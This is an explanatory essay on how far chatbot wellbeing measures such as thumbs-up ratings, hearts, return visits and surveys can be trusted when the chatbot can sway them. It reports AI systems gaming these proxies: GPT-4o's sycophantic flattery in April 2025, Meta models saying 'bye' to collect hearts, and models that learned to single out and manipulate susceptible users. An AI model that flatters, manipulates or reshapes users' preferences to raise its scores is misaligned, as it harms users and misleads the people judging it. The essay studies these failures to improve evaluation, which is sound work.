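# Judging wellbeing measures by how much the AI system can influence them

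## Wellbeing measures and the chatbots they judge

Nobody can directly observe whether people are better off for using a chatbot, so developers and researchers rely on wellbeing measures such as ratings, return visits, survey answers and health scales. But the chatbot being assessed talks to the people who produce these figures, and it can sometimes raise a figure without improving anyone's life. An update OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a well-documented example.

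### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing a new version of it on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The new version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

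As a result, the model became markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users beyond what the facts or their interests warranted. Some cases were merely silly. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. But the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger.

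The update did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use with those of people on the old version. Some expert testers, who talk to each version before launch, reported that the update felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impression and approved the update. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began a full return to an earlier version. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too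 much focus on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add detail on how the company chose this version. Engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too lavishly. After withdrawing HH, the company went back to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described it as too sycophantic as well.

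Flattery could raise every user measure that favoured HH in the A/B test. Someone who enjoys hearing that their idea is brilliant may press thumbs-up, prefer that answer to a cooler one, and return the next day. The agreement between these measures was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, since flattery alone could have raised them all. The testers were comparing the replies with a standard of good behaviour, so the pleasure of being agreed with counted for less in their judgment. Later experiments fit this reading. In two that Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* covers, people who had talked to a sycophantic model were more likely to say that they would use it again.

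The average user of HH may have been no worse off over those few days. The company approved the update based on A/B results that could not have established whether they were.

### Wellbeing and its proxies

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists say it is the satisfaction of a person's desires, and some of them count only the desires the person would keep if fully informed. Objective list theorists say certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people and that their value does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire.

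Judging a chatbot often doesn't require choosing between these three accounts. Suppose a chatbot's praise persuades someone to put their savings into a hopeless business. A hedonist may count the conversation as a small gain because the praise was pleasant, but on all three accounts the person is likely to be worse off over the following year.

None of the three gives a developer anything to record. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, which is one reason economists turned to preferences that they could infer from choices, while many psychologists rely on self-reports. Choices and self-reports are proxies, or measures, which people record in place of wellbeing. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from before chatbots. Google treated hours spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy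 viewers were with the videos. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that all other media are lying keep watching.

The channel of a proxy is the whole route from the person's state to the recorded number. For a thumbs-up, the route runs from how the user is doing, through the impression a reply makes and the user's decision to press the button, to the company's logs. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can attach a heart to a reply, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. A system that changes who reacts, or when, can change the total a good deal even if everyone's life stays the same.

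### How ratings enter training

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text, then tune it on examples of good replies. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People cannot score every reply, so developers usually train a second model to predict how people would judge a reply. This second model is called a reward model, or a preference model if it learns from comparisons.

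In the standard version, people see two replies, A and B, and pick one. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the usual formula for turning such choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the score that the preference model assigns to a reply, and training sets the scores so that the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being chosen, and if one is a point higher, people should prefer that reply about 73% of the time. The score combines everything that led people to choose a reply, whether accuracy, warmth or agreement with their own opinion. The chatbot's training then raises the score regardless of which of these produces the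 increase.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete case at Meta, using the hearts. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies from real conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict which ones had. They used it as a reward during training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and to check new versions of the chatbot before release. It looked excellent for checking new versions, because across ten versions that nobody had trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users.

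Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The helpfulness score in the table comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
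|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column needs some explanation. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The models learned this association. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had shown no sign of leaving, and both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Their tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have enjoyed the cheerfulness, and Han and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to the three goals sharing a fixed training budget, but it is hard to find a similarly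 innocent explanation for the goodbyes.

Meta took hearts as a sign of satisfaction partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But retention is also only a proxy for satisfaction, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that flattery can raise both hearts and retention.

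Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 after central banks had adopted monetary statistics as targets, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Meta's case, the reward model still predicted the direction of change in hearts quite well, but the relationship between hearts and a good conversation weakened. Testing how well the model predicts hearts can't detect that. The weight on hearts controlled the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a system is selected or trained to score well on a proxy, and Meta saw the repeated goodbyes only at the highest setting.

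### Three kinds of optimizer

An optimizer is whatever uses the proxy to improve. For a chatbot, this can be the model, the training process, or the developer choosing between versions. The distinction matters because one of these can influence a measure that another can't.

In Meta's experiment the main optimizer was the training process, which ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each. A developer choosing between models by their scores applies far less pressure per decision, but doesn't need to train on the measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site let a few favoured developers do this and publish only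 the scores they liked. Even if no votes were ever used for training, the best of 27 scores would tend to overstate how good the model that got it is, partly through luck and partly because the winner has more of whatever voters reward.

The model itself can also optimize the measure within a single conversation, for example by asking for a good rating or working out what a particular user likes to hear. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Training created the incentive, but the models tailored their behavior during the conversation, where a reviewer who samples typical exchanges would probably miss it.

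A developer's assurance that it does not train on a measure covers only part of the problem, because the developer can also use the measure to choose which model to release. If a company builds twenty versions of a model and releases whichever does best on a health survey, it is selecting for high survey scores, even if the survey is absent from the training data and the model has no information about it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both ways for GPT-4o, first to train the model and then to help decide whether to launch it.

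### Direct influence and causal distance

A restaurant could judge a waiter by a rating that each diner writes on a card at the table and hands to the waiter. Good advice about the menu would raise the rating, but so would a compliment, a free dessert, or standing beside the table while the diner fills in the card. If the restaurant instead used the diner's health a month later, the waiter could still affect the result a little, for instance by steering the diner away from bad oysters. But almost any way of affecting it would also make the diner's life better or worse.

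Direct influence is the part of a system's effect on a proxy that does not pass through the person's wellbeing. The waiter has a lot of direct influence over the card and almost none over the diner's health. Causal distance is how small the direct influence is and how hard it would be for the optimizer to increase it. The difficulty of increasing it matters because a waiter who has never thought of giving away desserts may have little direct influence on the card today, but plenty next week, once the restaurant starts paying bonuses for high ratings.

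A later measure is not necessarily more causally distant from the system it judges. If the restaurant posted a questionnaire a month after the meal, asking how the diner had liked the waiter, the compliment might still affect the answer. Return visits to a chatbot have the same weakness. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", and also described daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Returns may well be such a sign, and they come later than a thumbs-up, but HH had raised daily returns too.

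The further a measure is from an AI system's influence, the harder it is to detect the system's effect in it. A diner's health a month after a meal depends on sleep, infections and about ninety other meals, so one waiter's contribution is very hard to find. A comment card filled in at the table at least responds to the service. Because a measure can be far out of the system's reach and still be nearly useless, distance is one consideration in how far to believe a figure, alongside how well the figure tracks wellbeing. The argument for giving distance weight has a formal version, which holds only under certain conditions.

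Someone judging a wellbeing measure can start by tracing the paths through which the system could influence it, since this takes little effort and shows where direct influence is likely. Randomised experiments can then measure how large that influence is. Experiments on today's model may miss ways of influencing the measure that a better-trained model would find, so the next step is to train a system on the measure and see what it learns. The measure can then be compared with one outside the system's control. There is little basis for deciding how much weight to give each measure until these steps are done. A measure also needs protection once it is in use, because developers will want to improve a figure that people trust.

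## Why a measure the system can move deserves less trust

When a chatbot's rating goes up, some of the rise may come from people being better off and some from the chatbot influencing the rating directly. Training and selection act only on the total. Whether the rating still deserves trust afterwards depends on which part has grown.

### Splitting the effect on a measure

Let W stand for a person's wellbeing, M for the reading on the measure, and a for some feature of the chatbot that training can change, such as how much it praises people. The feature can change the reading by changing the person's life, and it can also change the reading with the person's life as it was. For a small change in a, the two effects add up:

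dM/da = (∂M/∂W)(dW/da) + ∂M/∂a

The product is the effect through wellbeing, which is how much the feature improves the person's life multiplied by how strongly the measure responds to such improvements. The last term is direct influence, the change in the reading with W held fixed.

Suppose a rating rises by half a point for each point of wellbeing. A little more praise raises wellbeing by 0.1 and also adds 0.4 directly to the rating, so the rating goes up by 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. Clearer advice about medication raises wellbeing by 0.6 and has no direct effect on the rating, so the rating goes up by 0.30. The advice raises wellbeing six times as much, but a developer who looks only at ratings will prefer the praise.

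The line between the two terms depends partly on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist counts the pleasure of being praised as part of W, while an objective list theorist who leaves pleasure off the list would count nearly all of that pleasure's effect on the rating as direct influence.

Developers usually replace one version of a chatbot with another. That isn't a small change, so the two effects may not sum to the total effect. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives definitions that still work for such changes. The table shows invented average ratings for a switch to a version that flatters users more and also improves their lives somewhat.

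| | Wellbeing as under the old version | Wellbeing as under the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's manner | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| New version's manner | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The total effect of the switch is 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2. Changing only people's wellbeing would add 0.4, which Pearl calls the indirect effect. Changing only the manner would add 0.5, the direct effect. The remaining 0.3 arises because, in this example, flattery works better on people who are already doing well. Pearl's general rule is that the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of switching back, here 0.4 − (3.4 − 4.2) = 1.2. Direct influence is therefore 0.5 or 0.8, depending on whether one holds wellbeing at its old or new level. A cautious reader would credit the new version with 0.4, since the rest of the rise would not have happened without the flattery.

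A developer could observe only the 3.0 and 4.2 ratings. The other two describe combinations that no user experiences, so an assessor has to infer them, usually with experiments and a causal diagram of the possible routes.

### Why direct influence grows under optimisation

A developer can raise the reading by improving wellbeing or by influencing the measure directly. Each further step by either route tends to take more effort than the last, so it makes sense to pursue both until the next step takes the same effort on each. If the effort per step grows in proportion to the distance already covered, and direct influence takes a quarter of the effort that real improvement takes at the same distance, then direct influence will account for four fifths of the total rise.

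For many measures, it is probably easier for a chatbot to raise the score directly than to improve someone's life. To improve a life, the chatbot has to understand the person's circumstances and give good advice, and the person has to follow it. Praise takes a sentence and raises the score at once. The reverse can be true of a measure such as a blood test, which is hard to change by talking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this means for language models. They consider an idealised training process that raises the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Take any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and let p be the share of replies that show it before training. Under weak optimisation pressure, the change in that share is approximately

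pressure × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Nothing in this expression depends on whether anybody wants the behaviour. If agreeing replies get higher rewards on average, training produces more of them.

The factor p(1 − p) matters for causal distance because it reflects how much the model's replies vary, and training needs that variation to change the model's behavior. It is 0.25 for a model that agrees with false beliefs half the time and about 0.01 for one that does so in 1% of replies, so the same reward gap initially changes the second model about 25 times more slowly. But Shapira and colleagues also show that under strong optimization pressure, a few rare replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the averages and even reverse the direction of change, so a model that hardly ever flatters now could still learn to.

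They then checked how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

To see whether this gap predicts behaviour, they had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on prompts where agreement got a higher reward, but the same procedure made the model more truthful on the other prompts. Optimising an imperfect reward can therefore improve some replies while making others worse, and an overall average may hide the harm.

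User ratings may be worse than ratings by hired annotators in this respect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person is more likely to share any mistaken belief the prompt contains. They did not test this, but thumbs-up ratings in a live chatbot do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

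### Why more data does not help

Random noise is much easier to deal with than the system's influence, because averaging more ratings reduces it. Suppose individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 ratings then has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.01. If flattery adds 0.2 to every rating, both averages rise by 0.2. That increase could be mistaken for chance with 100 ratings, but with 10,000 it is twenty standard errors and looks like a certain improvement.

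Epidemiologists have terms for this kind of error. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls an error differential if its size varies with another variable, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls it directed if one variable influences the measurement of another. When a chatbot flatters its users, the chatbot being assessed influences the measurement.

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of many versions can correct for luck by testing that version again on new users. But if it scored highest because it flattered users, the new test will not correct for that, because the version will flatter the new users too.

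The distribution of a measure's error also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, selecting for higher scores keeps improving outcomes, although the measure gradually becomes less informative among the top candidates. If instead the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, stricter selection helps only up to a point, after which the expected outcome falls back towards that of a random choice. Their rough rule for such errors is that selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9.

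The system's direct influence on a measure often depends on the goal too, since flattery may raise the measure most when a reply helps least. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, selecting on the measure still improves the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. But the paper also constructs a case in which large errors accompany poor outcomes, and selecting on the measure then drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

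El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system shows how a system's influence on people can create errors like these. In the simulation, a user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already recommended. The measure used to choose between systems underestimated this drift, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction across 100,000 candidate systems. Yet the system that ranked first on the measure scored only 986 for actual satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this toy model as evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a high correlation across all candidates is weak evidence that the top-scoring one is good.

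### What the criterion should be

The system should be able to affect the measure only through wellbeing. In terms of the formula, ∂M/∂a should be close to zero, while (∂M/∂W)(dW/da) should be large enough to detect. A measure that the system cannot affect at all, such as last year's rainfall in Oslo, fails the second condition and is useless for judging a chatbot.

If a new version of the AI system lowers wellbeing enough to take 0.3 off a rating, and its flattery adds 0.3, the rating stays the same. Someone who looks only at the total effect would wrongly conclude that the new version does no harm and has no influence on the measure.

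Direct influence can also lower a wellbeing score. A chatbot that encourages people to be candid about their low mood might lead them to report more symptoms on a depression questionnaire even as it helps them. A fall in a wellbeing score therefore needs the same scrutiny as a rise. Still, a developer who optimises the score will tend to remove the influences that lower it and keep those that raise it, so a heavily optimised score is more likely to be too high than too low.

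### How much less trust

An economic model gives an exact answer for a simple case. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a judge who has to estimate the quality of many subjects from data that the subjects can manipulate, as when a search engine ranks websites or a college reads test scores. Each subject's reading is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the subject's true quality, which is also the reading it would have if nothing depended on the result. The judge estimates quality as βx plus a constant, where x is the reading and β is the weight the judge puts on it. Gaming ability, γ, is how far this subject can push its reading up in response to that weight, and m is how manipulable the reading is for everyone.

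Frankel and Kartik do not discuss chatbots, so applying their model to chatbots is an interpretation. The subjects could be versions of a chatbot. Then η is how much a version improves its users' wellbeing, γ is how readily its training turns an incentive into direct influence on the measure, and β is the weight on the measure both in optimising the versions and in judging them. The model only requires that readings rise with the weight, and by different amounts for different versions, so the versions don't have to intend anything.

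The judge wants the average squared error to be small. If we measure η and γ as differences from their averages, the constant drops out and the estimate is βη + mβ²γ. Subtracting the true quality leaves an error of mβ²γ − (1 − β)η. Now suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Squaring the error and averaging gives

loss = (1 − β)² + m²β⁴

With m = 1, this is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from discounting real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from mistaking the effects of gaming for real differences. The second term grows fast because a higher weight causes more gaming and also passes more of it into the estimate.

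Fully trusting the data (β = 1) would be right if nobody responded to the policy. Once they do, it gives a loss of 1, the same as ignoring the data (β = 0).

A judge who notices the gaming can re-estimate how much weight to give the readings. If the readings were produced under weight β, the best weight is 1/(1 + β²). A judge who started from full trust (β = 1) would therefore cut the weight to 0.5. Gaming would then fall and the readings would improve, so the best weight would rise to 0.8, then drop to 0.61, and eventually settle at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point, and its loss is 0.318.

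The judge can do better still by committing in advance to a weight of about 0.59, which gives a loss of 0.289. At the fixed point, the judge already makes the best use of the readings, so lowering the weight slightly adds very little loss, while less gaming makes the readings more accurate. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the loss from gamed readings from 0.318 to 0.258, and underusing the readings adds only 0.031.

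The same equations give the results for readings that are easier or harder to manipulate. Ignoring the data gives a loss of 1 in every row.

| Manipulability m | Loss with full trust | Fixed-point weight (loss) | Best committed weight (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 (0.152) | 0.77 (0.141) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 (0.318) | 0.59 (0.289) |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 (0.500) | 0.42 (0.461) |

I would not read much into the exact weights, but the pattern is informative. Fully trusting an easily manipulated measure can be several times worse than having no data. But even then the best weight is well above zero, so the model doesn't support discarding a measure just because the system can influence it. Committing does only modestly better than the fixed point throughout the table, and most of the benefit comes from noticing the gaming at all.

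A commitment to a low weight is also hard to keep. When the judge uses a weight of 0.59, gaming is low enough that the readings deserve 0.74, so the judge will always be tempted to raise the weight. Frankel and Kartik add that competition makes the commitment harder to keep. A bank that underuses credit scores loses out to its rivals, even if underuse by all banks would make the scores more informative. Chatbot developers who compete on user ratings may be in a similar position.

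Many readers of a wellbeing figure have no effect on how anyone trains the chatbot. They have no reason to underuse the data, and should weight the figure according to the optimisation that has already happened. In the model this weight is 1/(1 + m²β²), where β is now the weight the developer used. If the developer used full weight, an outside reader should give the figure a weight of one half when m = 1 and one fifth when m = 2. If the developer gave the measure no weight, the reader can trust it fully, however easy it is to manipulate.

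This is the basic case for a held-out measure, one that nobody uses to train the system or to choose between versions. But it depends on the reading being equal to true quality when there is no incentive to raise it. A chatbot that has learned from thumbs-up ratings to flatter users may also score higher on a satisfaction survey that its developer has never used for either purpose.

### Where the model's advice changes

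In Frankel and Kartik's main model, an incentive produces only gaming. With chatbots it may also produce better answers, as it did on the prompts where reward favoured correction. Frankel and Kartik note that a judge should give a measure more weight than accuracy alone would justify to encourage effort, and less to limit the harm from gaming. Both considerations apply to a developer, since ratings can push a model towards clearer explanations and towards flattery that harms people, in a balance that will differ between measures.

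The advice can also reverse if gaming ability is itself valuable. A student who is good at preparing for tests may do well at college for the same reason. Under Frankel and Kartik's formula, with m = 1 and quality and gaming ability uncorrelated, the best weight is above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the judge wants to know. The same might be true of a chatbot that coaches people to stop smoking, where knowing what a user responds to and saying it is part of the job. That skill is unlikely to matter as much for a chatbot that answers medical questions.

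The best weight also depends on how a version's quality correlates with its ability to game the measure. If worse versions have more direct influence on the measure, gaming narrows the gap between the readings for good and bad versions. If gaming is also weak, the best weight can be slightly above 1, to scale the remaining differences back up. This exception seems unlikely to matter much for chatbots, because it disappears once the measure is even moderately easy to manipulate.

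### When every version inflates the reading equally

In this model, gaming reduces information only because subjects differ in their ability to do it. If γ is the same for all versions, each reading is too high by the same amount, and the judge can subtract it. The judge doesn't even need to know the amount if the aim is only to rank the versions. If flattery adds 0.3 to every version's rating, their order stays the same.

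This exception does not cover comparisons between people who use a chatbot and people who do not, because only the users' answers are inflated. To correct such a comparison, the assessor has to know how large the inflation is.

Rating scales also have a maximum. Suppose two versions deserve average ratings of 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, and each can raise its own rating by 1.5. Both end up at 5, and subtracting 1.5 from each won't recover the difference. Frankel and Kartik analyse a similar case where a reading can only be good or bad and every poor subject can fake a good one at the same cost. Say true quality is 0 or 1, half the subjects are poor, and faking costs 0.3. Taking readings at face value leads all the poor subjects to fake and gives a loss of 0.5. Treating everyone as average reduces the loss to 0.25. Committing to treat good and bad readings as only 0.3 apart removes the reason to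 fake and reduces the loss to about 0.12.

We also have little reason to expect inflation to be equal across models or users. Meta's three versions said goodbye at quite different rates, and the models in Williams and Carroll's experiment manipulated only some of their users. When inflation varies, an assessor has to identify it case by case. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing replies that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But using it requires a detector that recognises even implicit agreement with a false belief, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

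### When the system changes what people want

So far, we have assumed that W has a definite value that everyone could in principle agree on. This becomes doubtful if the chatbot changes the standard by which a person judges their own life. Someone who has used a companion chatbot for a year may report being very satisfied with having few friends, though their earlier self might have been appalled. The satisfaction could be a real gain in wellbeing or a product of direct influence, and we cannot use the formula to tell which until someone decides whose standard counts.

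The problem is hardest for desire theorists. A hedonist can count the pleasure at each moment without deciding which desires were legitimate, and an objective list theorist can count lost friendships as a loss whatever the person now thinks of them. But in practice nearly all wellbeing surveys depend on the respondent's own standards, so anyone who uses them faces some version of the problem.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses toy examples to study AI systems that can change the preferences they are judged by. In one, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always convert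 him, because the later positive ratings outweigh the first negative one.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would avoid this, but it fails in another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards.

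| Standard for judging the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Favours turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences, applied to the whole period | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay off even in a single step |
| Their initial preferences | Can lock people into old views or leave them miserable, like the poet |
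| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve beyond that course, and can still favour bad influence |
| Their preferences at each moment, with a ban on changing how these develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Their current preferences, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make and defend the choice |
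| Every preference they could come to have must favour the system over its absence | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Better data would not solve this, because their analysis already assumes full knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. If the example involved piano lessons that a child resents at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, most people would side with the later self. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so deciding which influence is legitimate requires a judgment from outside the mathematics.

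Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. People manage to help friends whose preferences change, usually without a theory of which self has authority. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs too. However, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which treats preferences as partly formed through interaction with AI, finds that the goal of alignment is still underdetermined without a view of which changes count as improvements. It proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence, such as those that persist and personalise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a reason to expect that influence to grow. People are more likely to trust a system that follows their values closely, and a system they trust is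 more likely to shape those values.

The last standard in the table suggests a workable test for judging a wellbeing figure, though it is too strict as a rule for what a system may do. The assessor can ask people what they want from their lives before they start using the chatbot and again later, then check whether the reported gain counts as a gain by both sets of answers. Better sleep would nearly always pass, but contentment with fewer friends often would not, and should be reported separately from the gains that do. The test will miss some real improvements, such as a new attitude to drinking that the person would at first have resented.

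## Tracing how the system can affect each measure

Before running any experiment, someone judging a wellbeing measure can draw a diagram of every way the chatbot's replies might affect the recorded number. This takes perhaps half an hour. The diagram won't show how large each effect is, but it often reveals one that nobody had considered.

### Drawing a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, nodes stand for things that can vary, and arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a path as any chain of connected nodes, whichever way the arrows point, and a directed path as one whose arrows all point the same way. A change in the first node of a directed path can therefore affect the last. No directed path may lead back to its starting point, so something that changes over time, such as mood, needs a separate node for each occasion.

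Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, rates the conversation when it ends, and answers a survey about their life a month later. Six nodes are enough for a first diagram of this case: the chatbot's replies, the user's mood at the end of the chat, the user's beliefs, the rating, the user's wellbeing over the following month, and the survey answer.

| Arrow | Reason for drawing it |
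|---|---|
| Replies → mood | Encouragement is pleasant |
| Replies → beliefs | The user may conclude that they are underpaid, or that the chatbot is wise |
| Mood → rating | People in a good mood tend to rate generously |
| Beliefs → rating | People reward advice that they think is good |
| Mood → wellbeing | Someone in good spirits may sleep better and be kinder at home |
| Beliefs → wellbeing | The user acts on them, and leaves the job or stays |
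| Wellbeing → survey answer | The survey asks about it |
| Beliefs → survey answer | Someone who thinks they made a brave choice may describe the same month more favourably |

Three directed paths lead from the replies to the survey answer. Two pass through wellbeing, one by way of mood and the other by way of beliefs. The third, replies → beliefs → survey answer, bypasses wellbeing. Direct influence is the combined effect of all directed paths that bypass wellbeing, so in this diagram the replies have some direct influence on the survey answer.

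The rating is a worse measure because both directed paths that lead to it bypass wellbeing. The user gives the rating before the month begins, so nothing that happens during the month can change it. This slightly understates the value of ratings, since someone who has used the chatbot for a year may rate today's chat partly on how last spring's advice turned out. But a new user with a serious question rates the answer too early to know whether it helped.

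The rating and the survey may still agree, because beliefs are a common cause of both. A user who has come to think the chatbot is wise may rate it highly and also give a rosy account of the month. In the diagram, this is the path rating ← beliefs → survey answer, which is not a directed path. Flattery could have produced the same kind of agreement between the measures that favoured HH.

To decide whether an arrow belongs, it helps to imagine setting one node by hand. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with Judea Pearl's example of a garden sprinkler. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is on learns something about the time of year, because people water their gardens only in some seasons. If they turn it on themselves, they learn nothing about the season, though the pavement still gets slippery. If we notice that a person talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, we may learn that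 they are lonely. An arrow from use to loneliness would mean that talking to the chatbot this much makes people lonely, and we could find that out only by getting people to do it.

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, while a missing arrow means that it does not, except through other nodes. It is safer to draw every arrow that can't be ruled out, and then to show the diagram to someone who wants to find mistakes in it.

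### Testing for an incentive

A directed path shows that the chatbot could influence a measure. Whether it would gain anything by doing so depends on what it is optimising. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with causal influence diagrams, which add two kinds of node to a causal diagram. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, and a utility node stands for what it tries to maximise. For a chatbot in training, these are the replies and the reward.

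They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control some variable X if, and only if, it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

This is called an instrumental control incentive, because controlling X is a means of getting reward. For the incentive to exist, controlling X must be useful and the agent must be able to do it.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It would gain from choosing users' initial opinions, but no path leads from its decision to those opinions. Users' opinions after reading the posts lie on a path from the decision to the clicks, so the system could have an incentive to influence them. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, the system may do better by showing posts that upset people.

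The exact definition compares two expected rewards. Suppose the best reply a chatbot could give has an expected rating of 4.2. Now keep everything about that reply the same, except that the user ends up with the beliefs that a plainer reply would have given them. If the expected rating falls to 3.8, the chatbot gains 0.4 by way of the user's beliefs and has an incentive to control them. This is Pearl's indirect effect again, with beliefs in the place of wellbeing. (Strictly, the difference has to exist for every optimal way of choosing replies.)

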